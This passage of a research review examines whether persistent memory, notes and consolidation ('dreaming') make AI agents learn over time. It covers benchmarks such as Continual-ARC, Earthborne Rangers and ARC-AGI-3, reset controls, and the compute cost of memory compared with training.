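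After 400 tasks, Hippo's agent solved 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the unseen ones, 24 and 22 points above the better of the two rivals. Hippo had 83 entries in memory by then, compared with 270 for Agent Workflow Memory and 665 for ReasoningBank. Song and colleagues suggest that new entries crowd out useful old ones when the agent retrieves only a few at a time, and that the agent keeps retrieving and applying wrong lessons.

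Hippo avoids this by consolidating its entries. Whenever it has a new lesson, it retrieves similar entries and has a language model check for overlaps and contradictions. It discards duplicates, and if two lessons conflict, it replaces them with a new entry that states when each applies. In the GitLab example, the agent should search the member list only if a name is cut short or ambiguous. EvoLib also retrieves similar entries, and tries to merge them with the new lesson into a more general one.

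The method of consolidation matters, as a WebArena test of several variants of Hippo showed:

| How the agent built its memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 64.2% |
| Separate summary of each attempt, old entries kept | 61.3% |
| Comparison of attempts, old entries kept | 70.1% |
| Comparison of attempts, repeated rewriting of old entries | 54.6% |
| Comparison of attempts, explicit additions and deletions | 72.9% |

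Most of Hippo's advantage on these tasks came from comparing attempts, and careful deletion added a little more. In the long sequence of software tasks, however, the version that only added entries finished 14 points behind the full system on the early tasks and 16 behind on the unseen ones, so consolidation seems to matter more as experience accumulates. Repeated rewriting did worst, scoring almost 10 points below the system with no memory. Each rewrite probably risks losing a detail or condition that made the original note useful.

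### Dreaming in commercial agents

Consolidation became a commercial feature in May 2026. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and stored memories for patterns and reorganises the memories between sessions. It can combine the experience of several agents, so it may find a mistake that each of them made only once. Developers can let dreaming change the memory automatically or approve the changes first.

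SiliconANGLE (2026) contrasts dreaming with compaction, the older practice of shortening a long conversation to fit in the context window. Dreaming covers many conversations and agents, while compaction works within a single agent's conversation.

Anthropic's announcement also reports that completion rates rose about sixfold with dreaming in tests by Harvey, a customer that uses the product for legal drafting. The agents must therefore have been completing no more than about a sixth of the tasks before. Anthropic describes neither the tasks nor a control, so the figure is best read as a company's statement about its own product.

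Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), published in November, explains the thinking behind the feature. Its starting point is that an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what will happen next. Park's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of the article, lists four layers of memory:

- Transcripts are the raw records of what users asked and what the agent did and saw.
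- Notes contain the observations, rules and plans that the agent judged important.
- Representations, such as a wiki, organise material by subject and link it together.
- Injected context is a short text that the harness places in the context window at the start of every session.

Dreaming moves material between these layers and corrects it along the way. It uses computation during the idle time between tasks. Anthropic connects this to "sleep-time compute", an idea from researchers at the company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley.

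### What models choose to write down

In one Anthropic experiment, Claude models answered a series of benchmark questions by querying a database. Each question started a new session, and only a folder of notes carried over. After each answer, the model was shown the correct one and could write a note. According to Park, memory raised Opus 5.5's average score from 0.655 to 0.838 and Sonnet 5.5's from 0.644 to 0.833. Opus 5 rose from 0.564 to about 0.82, so memory closed most of the gap between it and the newer models. The conditions favoured memory because the questions were related and the model received the correct answer after every attempt.

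Older models made poorer use of the same folder, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026). Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 gathered its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole cycle. After a wrong answer, it formed a hypothesis about the cause, tested it, and wrote down a rule with the evidence for it.

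Instructions helped the weaker model but could hurt the stronger ones. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time. When Anthropic told it to read them first and to test its hypotheses, its score nearly doubled. Sonnet 5 read its notes nine times out of ten without being told. But Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of their gains from memory under a rule to record only failures. The benefit of external memory therefore depends partly on the weights, because a model needs some skill at taking and using notes.

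Another experiment compared the notes two models kept while playing Pokémon Red, a long video game in which badges mark progress. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had won one badge and written 413 files in 225 folders, with separate files for battles, items and characters. Fable 5 had four badges and just 10 files. Nine were in two folders, and the one at the top level held its current goals, plans for coming battles and rules for using the memory.

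Much of what Sonnet 3.7 recorded soon went out of date, and the agent spent more and more time managing files. In one stretch of 17 steps, it created six files and deleted nine without making a move in the game. Fable 5 recorded strategies and rules it had tested, and left out facts always shown on screen, such as the player's position and money. For example, after seven failed attempts to catch one creature, it noted that changing the timing of the button presses had worked. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, concludes that agents should store what would be hard to rediscover.

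The comparison doesn't show how much of the progress came from better notes. Fable 5 is a far more capable model and would presumably have played better than Sonnet 3.7 with identical notes, or with none. Separating the effect of the notes from that of the model's capability would require a reset control for each model.

### Correcting notes and building a wiki

In the same game, dreaming corrected an error in the agent's notes. The agent had to cross a mountain from west to east, and it used a healing station on the west side as a landmark. It wrote down that the station was on the east side, concluded that it had already crossed, and walked off a one-way ledge that returned it to the earlier route. It fell back three times, retreated to a previous city and never reached the next one. Anthropic then ran dreaming on the same notes, which compared them with the transcripts, found the mistake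 and fixed it. With the corrected notes, the agent crossed the mountain. This single case doesn't show how often dreaming catches errors, but it shows that keeping transcripts is useful, because the mistake couldn't be detected from the note alone.

For a larger test, Anthropic used about 350,000 internal files, or 420 million tokens, from Stainless, a software company it had bought. Opus 5 agents explored the files over 128 sessions and wrote a wiki of linked pages, merging duplicates and checking statements against the originals. Anthropic then asked 25 questions about the files and measured how many of the marking criteria the answers met. 机器之心 gives these results:

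| What Claude could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
| Search and wiki together | 61% |

Even after 128 sessions, the wiki alone was worse than plain search. It was most useful for guiding the search, and the combination used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. The combination also scored eight points higher than search alone, but with only 25 questions, that gain is suggestive at best. Since the agents were reading files that others had written, the experiment is partway between document retrieval and learning from experience.

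Tests on legal documents suggest that a wiki helps more when answers require information from several files. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required this, Claude scored 87% with the wiki and 73% with search alone. On another task, where a search could often find each answer in a single file, the wiki brought no clear gain. In a third case, the wiki grew to 203 kilobytes, while the ten documents it was meant to organise totalled 115 kilobytes.

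The instructions for dreaming also affected the results. In a simulated company purchase, several agents wrote to one shared table of contract terms, overwrote each other's work and left terms out. Legal briefs based on that wiki covered 41 of 57 required facts. Anthropic had Claude study the failures and revise the instructions. Under the new instructions, one agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word, and coverage improved. This loop is similar to the one in *Memento-Skills*, but applied to the instructions for organising memory. It also relied on a list of the correct facts.

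The last layer, injected context, is loaded into every session, so the agent doesn't have to search for it. But it takes up room in every session, and a wrong note there affects all of them. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which is an index to the rest of its memory. One purpose of dreaming is to keep the injected text short by moving details to lower layers and leaving links to them.

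Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, a post on the blog of the company Hatchery, argues against this reorganising and in favour of keeping the raw logs and letting the agent search them when a question comes up. Kumar reports that this approach achieved the best results on all major memory benchmarks, and that dreaming added nothing to it with strong models. An agent searching the logs already knows the question, so it doesn't have to guess in advance what a summary should include. Anthropic's legal tests partly support Kumar, because the wiki brought no clear gain when each answer was in a single file. The results on mergers suggest that reorganising in advance can still help when the agent has to piece an answer together from many places.

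## Controlled tests of whether memory makes agents better

Suppose the claims agent files 60% of its claims correctly in its first week and 80% in its fourth. Its notes may have helped, but the later claims may also have been easier, or the clinics may have bought better scanners. A flat score is just as hard to interpret, because the agent may have learned while the claims got harder.

A reset control measures how much an agent's memory helps. Suppose an agent that keeps notes while filing claims improves its success rate by 20 points, reaching 80% in the fourth week. In the control, a copy of the agent files the same claims with its memory wiped before each one. If the copy also reaches 80% in the fourth week, the notes added nothing. If it reaches only 50%, the notes added 30 points, which is more than the 20-point rise suggested.

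This problem occurs in practice. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) gave agents a series of puzzles in which each type appeared several times. With every model they tried, an agent that kept nothing between puzzles did worse on later appearances of a type than on the first, presumably because the later puzzles happened to be harder. An agent with useful notes could have scored the same on early and later appearances and seemed to learn nothing.

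A reset control shows whether memory helped, but not what the agent learned. An agent that has written down where the CMS1500 form goes will beat its reset version on every later CMS1500, and so will an agent that has become better at working out filing rules in general. To tell them apart, the tester needs held-out tasks, such as claims from a country whose forms are new to the agent. A better way of working out rules still helps on those claims, but the note is useless.

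Memory can improve an agent's results over the reset even when its contents come from unrelated tasks. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), agents worked through a series of research tasks on energy systems and wrote "insight cards" about their experiments, with the evidence for each claim and the conditions under which it fails. Before each task, an agent received the cards from its earlier tasks, cards from an unrelated series, or none. With Sonnet and GPT-5.4, the unrelated cards improved the final results about as much as the relevant ones did, so the gain probably didn't come from knowledge of energy systems. The cards may have contained general advice on running experiments, or just prompted the models to work more carefully. Cards also sometimes did harm, for example when an agent applied an earlier lesson too strongly.

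### A stream of returning puzzles

Lenton and colleagues built their test from ARC, a collection of puzzles based on François Chollet's argument that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured cells into another, such as drawing diagonal lines from each coloured cell. The solver must work out the rule from a few examples. The puzzles need no knowledge beyond basics such as counting, so a gain from memory is less likely to come from notes that remind the model of something it learned in training.

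The stream has 25 rules and 200 puzzles, eight for each rule. Software generates a new grid for every puzzle, so an agent can reuse a rule but never an old answer. Up to four rules are active at a time. Each rule appears in a burst of about three puzzles, then does not appear for about thirty before it may return. The longest gap was 141 puzzles. New rules keep appearing until about halfway through the stream. Every puzzle has a label identifying its rule, which the agent can use to look up its notes.

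The agent has a budget of 16 units for each puzzle. When it submits an answer, it learns only whether the answer is right, and a wrong answer uses one unit. It can also spend one unit on a demonstration, which shows the same rule applied to another grid. It can buy up to eight demonstrations, and the eighth wrong answer ends the puzzle. An agent that buys three demonstrations, makes one mistake and then solves the puzzle has spent 4 units. An agent that fails the puzzle loses all 16. An agent that remembers the rule and applies it correctly spends nothing.

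After the stream, the researchers froze the agent, including its memory, and gave it two tests of 100 puzzles each. The seen test has four new puzzles for each of the 25 rules. The held-out test has 100 rules that never appeared in the stream. ARC rules share many operations, such as filling cells or shifting objects, so an agent that stored these operations could in principle do better on the held-out test too.

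Two measures compare the agent with its reset. L is the share it learned during the stream:

L = (U₀ − U) / Λ, where Λ = U₀ − U*

U is the agent's average spending per puzzle. U₀ is what the same agent spends when its memory is wiped before each puzzle. U* is what it would spend with perfect memory. It would spend as much as the reset agent when a rule first appears and nothing when the rule returns. Λ is therefore the most any memory could save. L is 1 for perfect memory, 0 for memory that saves nothing, and negative for memory that makes the agent worse.

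On the tests after the stream, S is the share of the reset agent's spending that the learner saves:

S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

As an invented example, suppose a stream has one rule that appears four times. The reset agent uses 8 units each time, so U₀ is 8. With perfect memory it would use 8, 0, 0 and 0, an average of 2, so Λ is 6. The real agent takes good notes but still checks them with a demonstration or two, so it uses 8, 4, 2 and 2, an average of 4. L is (8 − 4) / 6, or 0.67. If the agent then uses 2 units per puzzle on the seen test, where the reset agent uses 8, S is 0.75. If it uses 11.4 on the held-out test, where the reset agent uses 12, S is 0.05. These scores would mean that the agent has learned its one rule well but almost nothing that carries over to other rules.

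### What the harnesses learned

Most runs used an off-the-shelf harness called prime-agent with either the small Qwen3.5-9B or the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. Each puzzle started in a new conversation, and only the agent's stored notes and files carried over.

Lenton and colleagues also ran two simple systems for comparison. A demonstration cache stores every demonstration the agent has paid for, without taking notes, and shows it again for free when the rule returns. A program library asks the model for a Python program that reproduces the demonstrations and stores the program if it works. When the rule returns, the library runs the stored program first and asks the model for a repair only if the answer is wrong.

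The table gives S for each system, with 95% intervals in brackets. The intervals show how much S might change with a different selection of puzzles. If an interval includes zero, the saving could be due to chance.

| What the system kept | Qwen, seen | Qwen, held-out | GLM, seen | GLM, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.37 [0.26, 0.51] | −0.01 | 0.44 [0.34, 0.57] | −0.02 [−0.11, 0.06] |
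| Library of programs | 0.65 [0.46, 0.86] | 0.03 [−0.02, 0.09] | 0.81 [0.59, 1.00] | 0.05 [−0.06, 0.14] |
| Notes, harness as shipped | −0.01 [−0.04, 0.03] | −0.01 [−0.05, 0.03] | 0.12 [−0.03, 0.27] | 0.00 [−0.11, 0.10] |
| Notes, with expert guidance | 0.03 [−0.08, 0.13] | about 0 | 0.74 [0.64, 0.84] | 0.07 [−0.02, 0.16] |
| Trained weights | 0.57 [0.48, 0.67] | 0.29 [0.23, 0.35] | not tested | not tested |

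The harness as shipped produced no saving for Qwen. GLM's saving was 0.12 in the run shown and 0.25 [0.17, 0.33] over three runs, a real gain but well below the 0.44 it got with the demonstration cache. The agents had access to everything the cache stored but didn't keep it.

GLM's problem was mostly retrieval. It had written a rule in words for every task, but prime-agent showed it only six stored entries per puzzle and chose them before receiving the puzzle. The model received the right rule on 40 of 154 returns. In the formula for an agent with memory, p_LLM may well have been high for the right note, but μ was low.

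OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna made no measurable saving in any of three harnesses, for a different reason in each. In prime-agent, a note survived to the next session only if the agent marked it as global, which it never did. Hermes-agent loaded its skills every time a rule returned, but they contained general advice that had no effect on spending. Openclaw never moved anything into its long-term memory. When the researchers told the agents to store anything that might help, Luna's saving in prime-agent rose to 0.42 [0.29, 0.55], but there was still no clear gain in the other two harnesses.

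Much more specific instructions, called "expert guidance", did work. They told the agent to write a Python program for each rule, check it against the demonstrations, save it under the rule's label and reuse it. GLM's saving on seen tasks rose to 0.74, and Luna's to between 0.62 and 0.72 in all three harnesses. So the software could store and return useful material, and the models could produce it, but they didn't work out for themselves what was worth keeping. The 0.74 therefore shows what memory can do when people who already know how the agent should learn tell it what to keep.

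Even then, GLM saved only 0.07 on held-out tasks, and the interval includes zero. A program that draws diagonal lines doesn't help with a task that requires tiling copies of a shape.

### The same teacher, through notes and through weights

Guidance alone didn't help Qwen. Lenton and colleagues therefore had GLM play the whole stream and write the notes, and let Qwen play each puzzle with the notes GLM had at that point. GLM left 106 notes and files, but Qwen's saving on seen tasks was only 0.06 [−0.01, 0.14]. The saving was no larger when GLM alone had the expert guidance. Qwen saved a clear amount, 0.34 [0.26, 0.42], only when both models had the guidance, and it still saved nothing measurable on held-out tasks. These figures are upper bounds because they don't count the feedback GLM used. In *Learning on the Job*, by contrast, two large models each gained from notes the other had written.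 A weaker model seems to need both good notes and instruction in how to use them.

The alternative was to train GLM's help into Qwen's weights. In a method called DAgger, Qwen plays a puzzle and GLM gives the reply it would have made at each point Qwen reaches. The developer then trains an adapter on Qwen to make its replies more like GLM's. GLM could read the expert guidance during this process, but Qwen couldn't. The trained Qwen saved 0.57 on seen tasks, somewhat less than the program library. But it also saved 0.29 [0.23, 0.35] on held-out tasks, where no note-taking system in the study had a measurable gain.

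Some of that 0.29 came from learning to use the harness, prime-agent. The untrained Qwen solved 18 of the 100 held-out tasks there, against 31 in a simple loop with no tools. But training must have improved its puzzle-solving too, because the trained Qwen solved 47 to 52, more than the untrained one solved in the simple loop or with guidance (22 to 33). When the adapter trained on the games of two users, who had 50 rules between them, the held-out saving rose to 0.40. With four users and 100 rules, it was about the same, at 0.39.

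In this experiment, the same teacher passed on a transferable skill through weights but only task-specific knowledge through notes. This doesn't show that weight training is better than memory in general, because DAgger depends on a stronger model that can show the weaker one what to do at every step, and the researchers' attempts to train Qwen without a teacher failed.

The negative results for memory have other limits. The main runs used fairly small models on the easiest edition of ARC. Some of prime-agent's own skills failed to load, so the "as shipped" figures may be too low. None of the systems tried to store the shared building blocks of the rules. Lenton and colleagues mention earlier ARC work in which a memory of general concepts, extracted from solved puzzles, raised a language model's score above what it achieved without memory. Transfer through notes may therefore be possible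 with a better way of writing them.

### Tests closer to ordinary work

Abstract puzzles may be an unfair test of memory, since real jobs have regularities that an agent can learn. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) covers six fields, including software engineering, database queries and forecasting disease outbreaks. The tasks in each field share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or the habits of an opponent in a game, which an agent can discover over several tasks only if it remembers the earlier ones. The benchmark measures the gain from remembering, averaged over five runs, with the tasks in different orders where possible.

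*Continual Learning Bench* compared systems that differed in how selective they were about what the model saw. The simplest kept the whole history in the context window. Another gave the model a notepad to update at each step. A third, the commercial memory system Mem0, automatically extracted facts and retrieved the ten most relevant. The models included Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Keeping the whole history worked better than using the dedicated memory systems. Agents often read too much into their latest observations or failed to reuse what they had learned earlier.

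This fits Kumar's argument for keeping raw logs. But a plain history can only grow until it fills the context window, and a claims agent that has handled ten thousand claims passed that point long ago.

The choice of tasks can also hide the harm that memory does. Shu and colleagues built AgentCL, a benchmark in which later tasks deliberately reuse parts of earlier ones, and compared it with ordinary series of tasks that may have little in common. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep state over long periods, reports that the ordinary series hid losses from memory that appeared once the researchers controlled what could be reused. This is probably because an agent has little reason to rely on its notes when tasks are unrelated, so good and bad memory systems score about the same. A developer who tests only on unrelated tasks could deploy a harmful memory system without noticing.

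### Practising one game

The research organisation Epoch AI tests learning with the board game Earthborne Rangers, in which a player explores a wilderness and tries to complete 21 objectives. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have learned it in training, and people may need dozens of games to master it. The agent plays the same opening segment repeatedly and can keep a folder of notes. Epoch AI tells the agent that only its last few games count, so it can experiment in the earlier ones.

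Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported almost no learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played up to 30 games each, and their scores stayed roughly flat, far below an experienced human's score of 20 objectives. The main tactical problem was fatigue, a penalty that removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck is empty. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round, compared with about 3.5 for random play and about 0.6 for an expert. The agents also explored little and tended to keep building the same sort of deck. A written guide with an expert's advice raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although Epoch AI later found a larger effect with more detailed instructions.

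Newer models have surpassed that result. Epoch AI's regularly updated benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, now includes a control. One run has ten games, of which only the last two count, and another has just two games, in which the agent knows it must score well immediately. The learning score is the best counted game in the ten-game run minus the best in the two-game run. At the time of an outside audit in July, learning scores were zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten games than with two in one setting, and other leading models gained two to three.

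The short run still allows notes, so the control measures the value of extra practice and doesn't isolate the effect of the notes. Harness settings also affect scores. When Epoch AI changed the point at which the harness summarises a long conversation, GPT-5.5's score moved by 13 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, which is about as much as most recent models gain from practice.

A high score can also come from a single discovery. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let the model bypass much of the fatigue and travel that the benchmark is meant to test. The best human player also used the card, which Epoch AI has since banned.

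The outside auditors, Generality Labs, thought the set-up held the agents back. They found notes full of irrelevant anecdotes and unresolved contradictions, and suggested that the harness force the agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined, because it regards keeping good notes as part of the ability it wants to measure. The published scores therefore show what models do on their own initiative, and might be higher with forced reorganisation. They also come from repeated play of one game, Earthborne Rangers, and an agent that gets better at it hasn't necessarily become better at learning new games.

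### When tools and facts change

Real workplaces change while an agent is learning. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, from September 2026, tests agents whose harness grows in stages as developers add tools, skills and specialist agents that the main agent can delegate to. It has 802 tasks in 17 series, and agents repeat their earlier tasks at each stage.

In one mode, the agent carries no experience forward, so any change in its results on old tasks comes from the larger harness. Performance on previously solved tasks could fall sharply. In the worst case, when specialist agents were added, the retention measure was −34.7%. The model's weights stayed the same, but it had more options and therefore more chances to choose badly. A growing skill library could cause the same problem.

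In the other mode, agents carried experience forward, with mixed results. MemToolAgent raised the score on one set of tool-using office tasks to 38.6%. On the harder professional tasks of Agents' Last Exam, most memory methods scored close to or below the agent that carried nothing forward. Methods that protected old abilities often made the agent slower to adopt new tools. A rising average score can also hide losses on tasks that the agent used to handle.

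Facts go out of date too. If the insurer moves the CMS1500 from finance to medical records, nothing in the old note's wording shows that it is now wrong. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tested models on notes like this. Each note linked to its source, but the model could check only a limited number of links. The models often relied on an outdated note without checking whether its source had changed.

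Editing the notes as facts change can remove outdated values, but it can also delete facts that are still correct. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method that retrieves the five stored facts closest to each new one and has a model keep, rewrite or delete each of them. Only 1.3% of the final answers were out of date, but for 13.3% of the facts, the search returned neither an old nor a new version. The model had deleted facts about other subjects that the new information didn't affect. The claims agent could similarly lose its rule for dental forms when updating the one for the CMS1500.

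Repeated rewriting can damage notes even when nothing in the world has changed. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), a model repeatedly condensed records of past attempts into a memory of limited size. GPT-5.4 could solve every problem in one set of ARC puzzles without memory, but it scored 54% when it used general lessons it had written from the correct solutions to those same problems. *Useful Memories Become Faulty* attributes the drop to the rewriting, since the solutions were all correct. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, memory helped for about the first 20 updates. The score then declined, and by the hundredth update it was lower than the score without memory.

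Keeping every entry avoids this damage, at least over short periods. *AMBER* (2026) compared web agents that add to their memory with agents that overwrite it. When a website rejected an action, only 7.5% of the overwritten memories still contained the rejection after three steps. The overwriting agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for agents that kept everything. But these tests covered single tasks, in which an error message stays true until the task ends. Over hundreds of software tasks, the version of Hippo that only added entries fell well behind the one that also deleted them. Recent entries are probably worth keeping word for word, but older ones need checking.

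### NVIDIA's 100% on ARC-AGI-3

The most striking evidence for what a harness can do comes from ARC-AGI-3, the newest edition of ARC. It replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system, AVO, had completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games using Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 scored 30% at baseline and 100% within AVO.

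AVO adds to a plain model persistent memory, tools for writing and running code, and a supervisor that monitors the overall search and can step in when progress stalls. NVIDIA credits the complete system with the gain. The jump from 30% to 100% reflects all of these additions together, so it doesn't show how much memory contributed.

The closest thing to a controlled test involves another model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, compares two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that Astra saves during a game. The other preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses it when the conversation gets long.

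| Reasoning effort | Astra's own notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

Preserving the reasoning raised the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 60 at medium effort, with the same weights. It also cost less, because the model didn't have to work things out again. If Opus 5 was losing track in the same way, a large part of AVO's gain could have come from memory. But this is a guess based on a different model tested on different games, and AVO's tools and supervisor may have contributed just as much.

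The memory in Astra's test works within a single game. It stops the agent from forgetting on level five what it discovered on level two, so it helps even though the game is new. The notes in Continual-ARC, by contrast, carry experience from earlier tasks to later ones. Memory can therefore help a great deal on a long, unfamiliar task, because the agent gathers most of the useful material along the way. ARC Prize's comparison of harnesses doesn't show whether the agent then does better on the next unfamiliar game. Lenton and colleagues mention another harness that keeps notes on each ARC-AGI-3 game from one run to the next. It has almost solved the public games, but nobody has tested it on games it hasn't already played.

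### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how closely the held-out tasks resemble the earlier ones. Memento-Skills and Hippo both improved results on new tasks, but those tasks came from subjects or kinds of work that the agent had already practised. In Continual-ARC, a held-out task has a different rule, and notes gave no measurable help. These results are compatible if notes help on similar tasks but not much beyond them, as Wang's coverage radius would predict. Notes would then be more likely to help an insurance office that starts to receive a slightly revised form than one that moves into a new line of business.

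The quality of feedback also matters. A Continual-ARC agent learns only that an answer was wrong, and it has to use up resources to learn more. In Anthropic's database experiment, where memory helped a great deal, the model saw the correct answer after every attempt. Correct answers aren't enough, as GPT-5.4's fall from 100% to 54% shows, because the agent must also draw a usable lesson from them.

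Stronger models tend to do that better. Epoch AI found that more capable models take better notes and gain more from practice, and the expert guidance that greatly improved GLM's results did not help Qwen. Older negative findings may therefore not apply to current systems. The July result on Earthborne Rangers was out of date within three months, and the main models in Continual-ARC were far from the strongest available. There is less reason to expect stronger models to close the gap between seen and held-out tasks. GPT-6 Luna, which is stronger than Qwen, also showed no measurable savings on held-out tasks in any of the three harnesses, even with guidance that worked very well on seen tasks.

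Instructions and retrieval account for much of what remains. The same stored rule can help or hurt depending on when the agent sees it. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) held the model's original answers fixed and varied only which tasks a stored rule for repairing them applied to. A rule that improved results on its own type of task caused losses when the system retrieved it for every task. Similarly, if the claims agent applied its correct note about the CMS1500 to all billing forms, it would misfile the others.

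These factors also interact, so it is risky to generalise from any one system. *SCLATE* (2026) ran ten models in three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and Hermes), with either the harness's own memory or an external system such as Mem0. The models differed widely in how they used the same harness and memory, so a memory system that works well for one model may be of little use to another.

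## What memory costs in computation and what it is worth

A useful memory can make an agent much better at its work, yet building one takes very little computation compared with training the model.

### Counting the operations

When a model processes a token, it uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP per token at run time. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, explains that this pass takes about twice as much computation as running the model, because it calculates the effect of changing both the weights and their inputs. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

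A model with N = 10^11 active parameters reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after training on 10^25 / (6 × 10^11), or about 17 trillion, tokens of text. N counts only the weights used for each token, which in some models are only part of the total.

Suppose the claims agent runs on this model and handles 10,000 claims, processing 100,000 tokens on each, including the notes it writes. Those 10^9 tokens take 2 × 10^11 FLOP each, or 2 × 10^20 FLOP in total. This is 0.002% of 10^25 FLOP, and most of it is used to file claims, which the agent would have to do anyway.

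The 2N rule leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to the earlier ones in the context window. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) puts this at about 2 × layers × context length × width (the length of the model's internal vectors). A model with 80 layers and a width of 10,000 has roughly 10^11 parameters. With 100,000 tokens in its context window, the extra computation is 1.6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 80% of the amount given by the 2N rule. But even doubling the agent's total would bring it to only 0.004% of the threshold.

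Searching the notes takes almost no computation. Comparing a question with one stored vector takes one multiplication and one addition for each number in the vector. The best encoders produce vectors of several thousand numbers, according to *VectorLiteRAG* (2025). With 4,000 numbers per vector, comparing a question with a million notes takes 2 × 4,000 × 10^6 = 8 × 10^9 FLOP, which is 4% of what the model uses to process a single token. In tests for *Octen-WebGR* (2026), a single graphics chip searched 17 million vectors 5,200 times a second. With very large collections, however, the search can become the bottleneck, according to *RAGMark* (2026). For an agent's own notes, reading the results takes far more computation than finding them. If the search returns 1,000 tokens of notes, the model uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP to read them, 25,000 times as much as the search of a million notes.

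### The same total with and without learning

Suppose two copies of the claims agent each process 100,000 tokens per claim and write notes at the end. One keeps its notes, and the harness deletes the other's before the next claim, as in a reset control. After 10,000 claims, both have used 2 × 10^20 FLOP, but the first may file the CMS1500 correctly 88% of the time and the second only 20%, as in the earlier example. Copying notes takes practically no computation. If a company gave the first agent's notes to a new agent that had used no run-time compute, the new agent would file the form just as well from its first claim.

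Total run-time compute across deployments measures how much people use a model, which may matter for other reasons, but it doesn't detect learning. A million such agents use 2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 20 times the EU's training threshold, whether or not any of them learns.

### When memory saves computation

An agent with good notes often uses less computation. In *GenericAgent* (2026), an agent repeated eight tasks after storing the procedures that had worked. The repeat runs used 61% to 92% fewer tokens than the first runs.

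In *Grounding Agent Memory*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) tested less repetitive work at Microsoft. An agent running on GPT-5.4 answered 40 different questions about an unfamiliar database, whose layout changed without notice halfway through. After each question, a second agent saw the grade and wrote notes. In one version, the second agent could also query the database to check a note before saving it. The table gives averages over five runs. Tokens per correct answer are calculated from the other figures.

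| What the agent could use | Correct answers | Input tokens | Input tokens per correct answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 39% | 3.14 million | 201,000 | $3.38 |
| Full record of earlier questions | 61% | 5.42 million | 222,000 | $2.01 |
| Notes | 70% | 2.13 million | 76,000 | $1.99 |
| Notes checked against the database | 73% | 1.69 million | 58,000 | $1.68 |

One question was how many office products had reviews but no entry in the table of attributes. Without memory, the agent made seven queries and got the answer wrong. With ordinary notes it made nine and got it right, and with checked notes it needed only two, because it had a note on how to link the tables.

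These figures leave out the tokens that the second agent used to write and check the notes. With checked notes, the main agent gave about 29 correct answers. At the memoryless agent's rate of input tokens per correct answer, those would have taken 5.9 million input tokens, 4.2 million more than the main agent used. Writing and checking the notes would therefore have to take over 100,000 input tokens per question to cancel the saving. Token counts are also only a rough guide to FLOP, since a provider can reuse earlier calculations for text that the model reads repeatedly.

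Other memory systems use more computation than they save. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), which tests memory for healthcare assistants, found that most methods used more tokens to build the memory than to answer questions with it, and that several computationally intensive methods did not perform correspondingly better. In *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026), an agent with an empty memory averaged 29,000 input tokens per task across six benchmarks, while several memory systems in the same harness averaged 31,000 to 42,000.

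The balance also depends on the type of task. *Beyond Semantic Organization* (2026) compared memory systems with simply keeping the full history in the context window. The systems saved 38% to 68% of tokens on web research, which involves long documents. On web shopping, where each page is short and the situation changes often, two of them, HippoRAG 2 and Mem0, used 13% to 15% more. So a fall in run-time compute is no more reliable a sign of learning than a rise.

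### Compute-equivalent gain

Since FLOP totals don't show what memory is worth, researchers need another way to compare it with training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (December 2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. It applies to any technique that improves a finished model, such as a better prompt, a web browser, or fine-tuning (a small amount of further training).

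To calculate a technique's compute-equivalent gain, a researcher measures the score of a model trained with compute C, then adds the technique and measures the new score. The researcher then estimates C', the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the new score. The gain is C'/C. A gain of 5 means that the technique improved the score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

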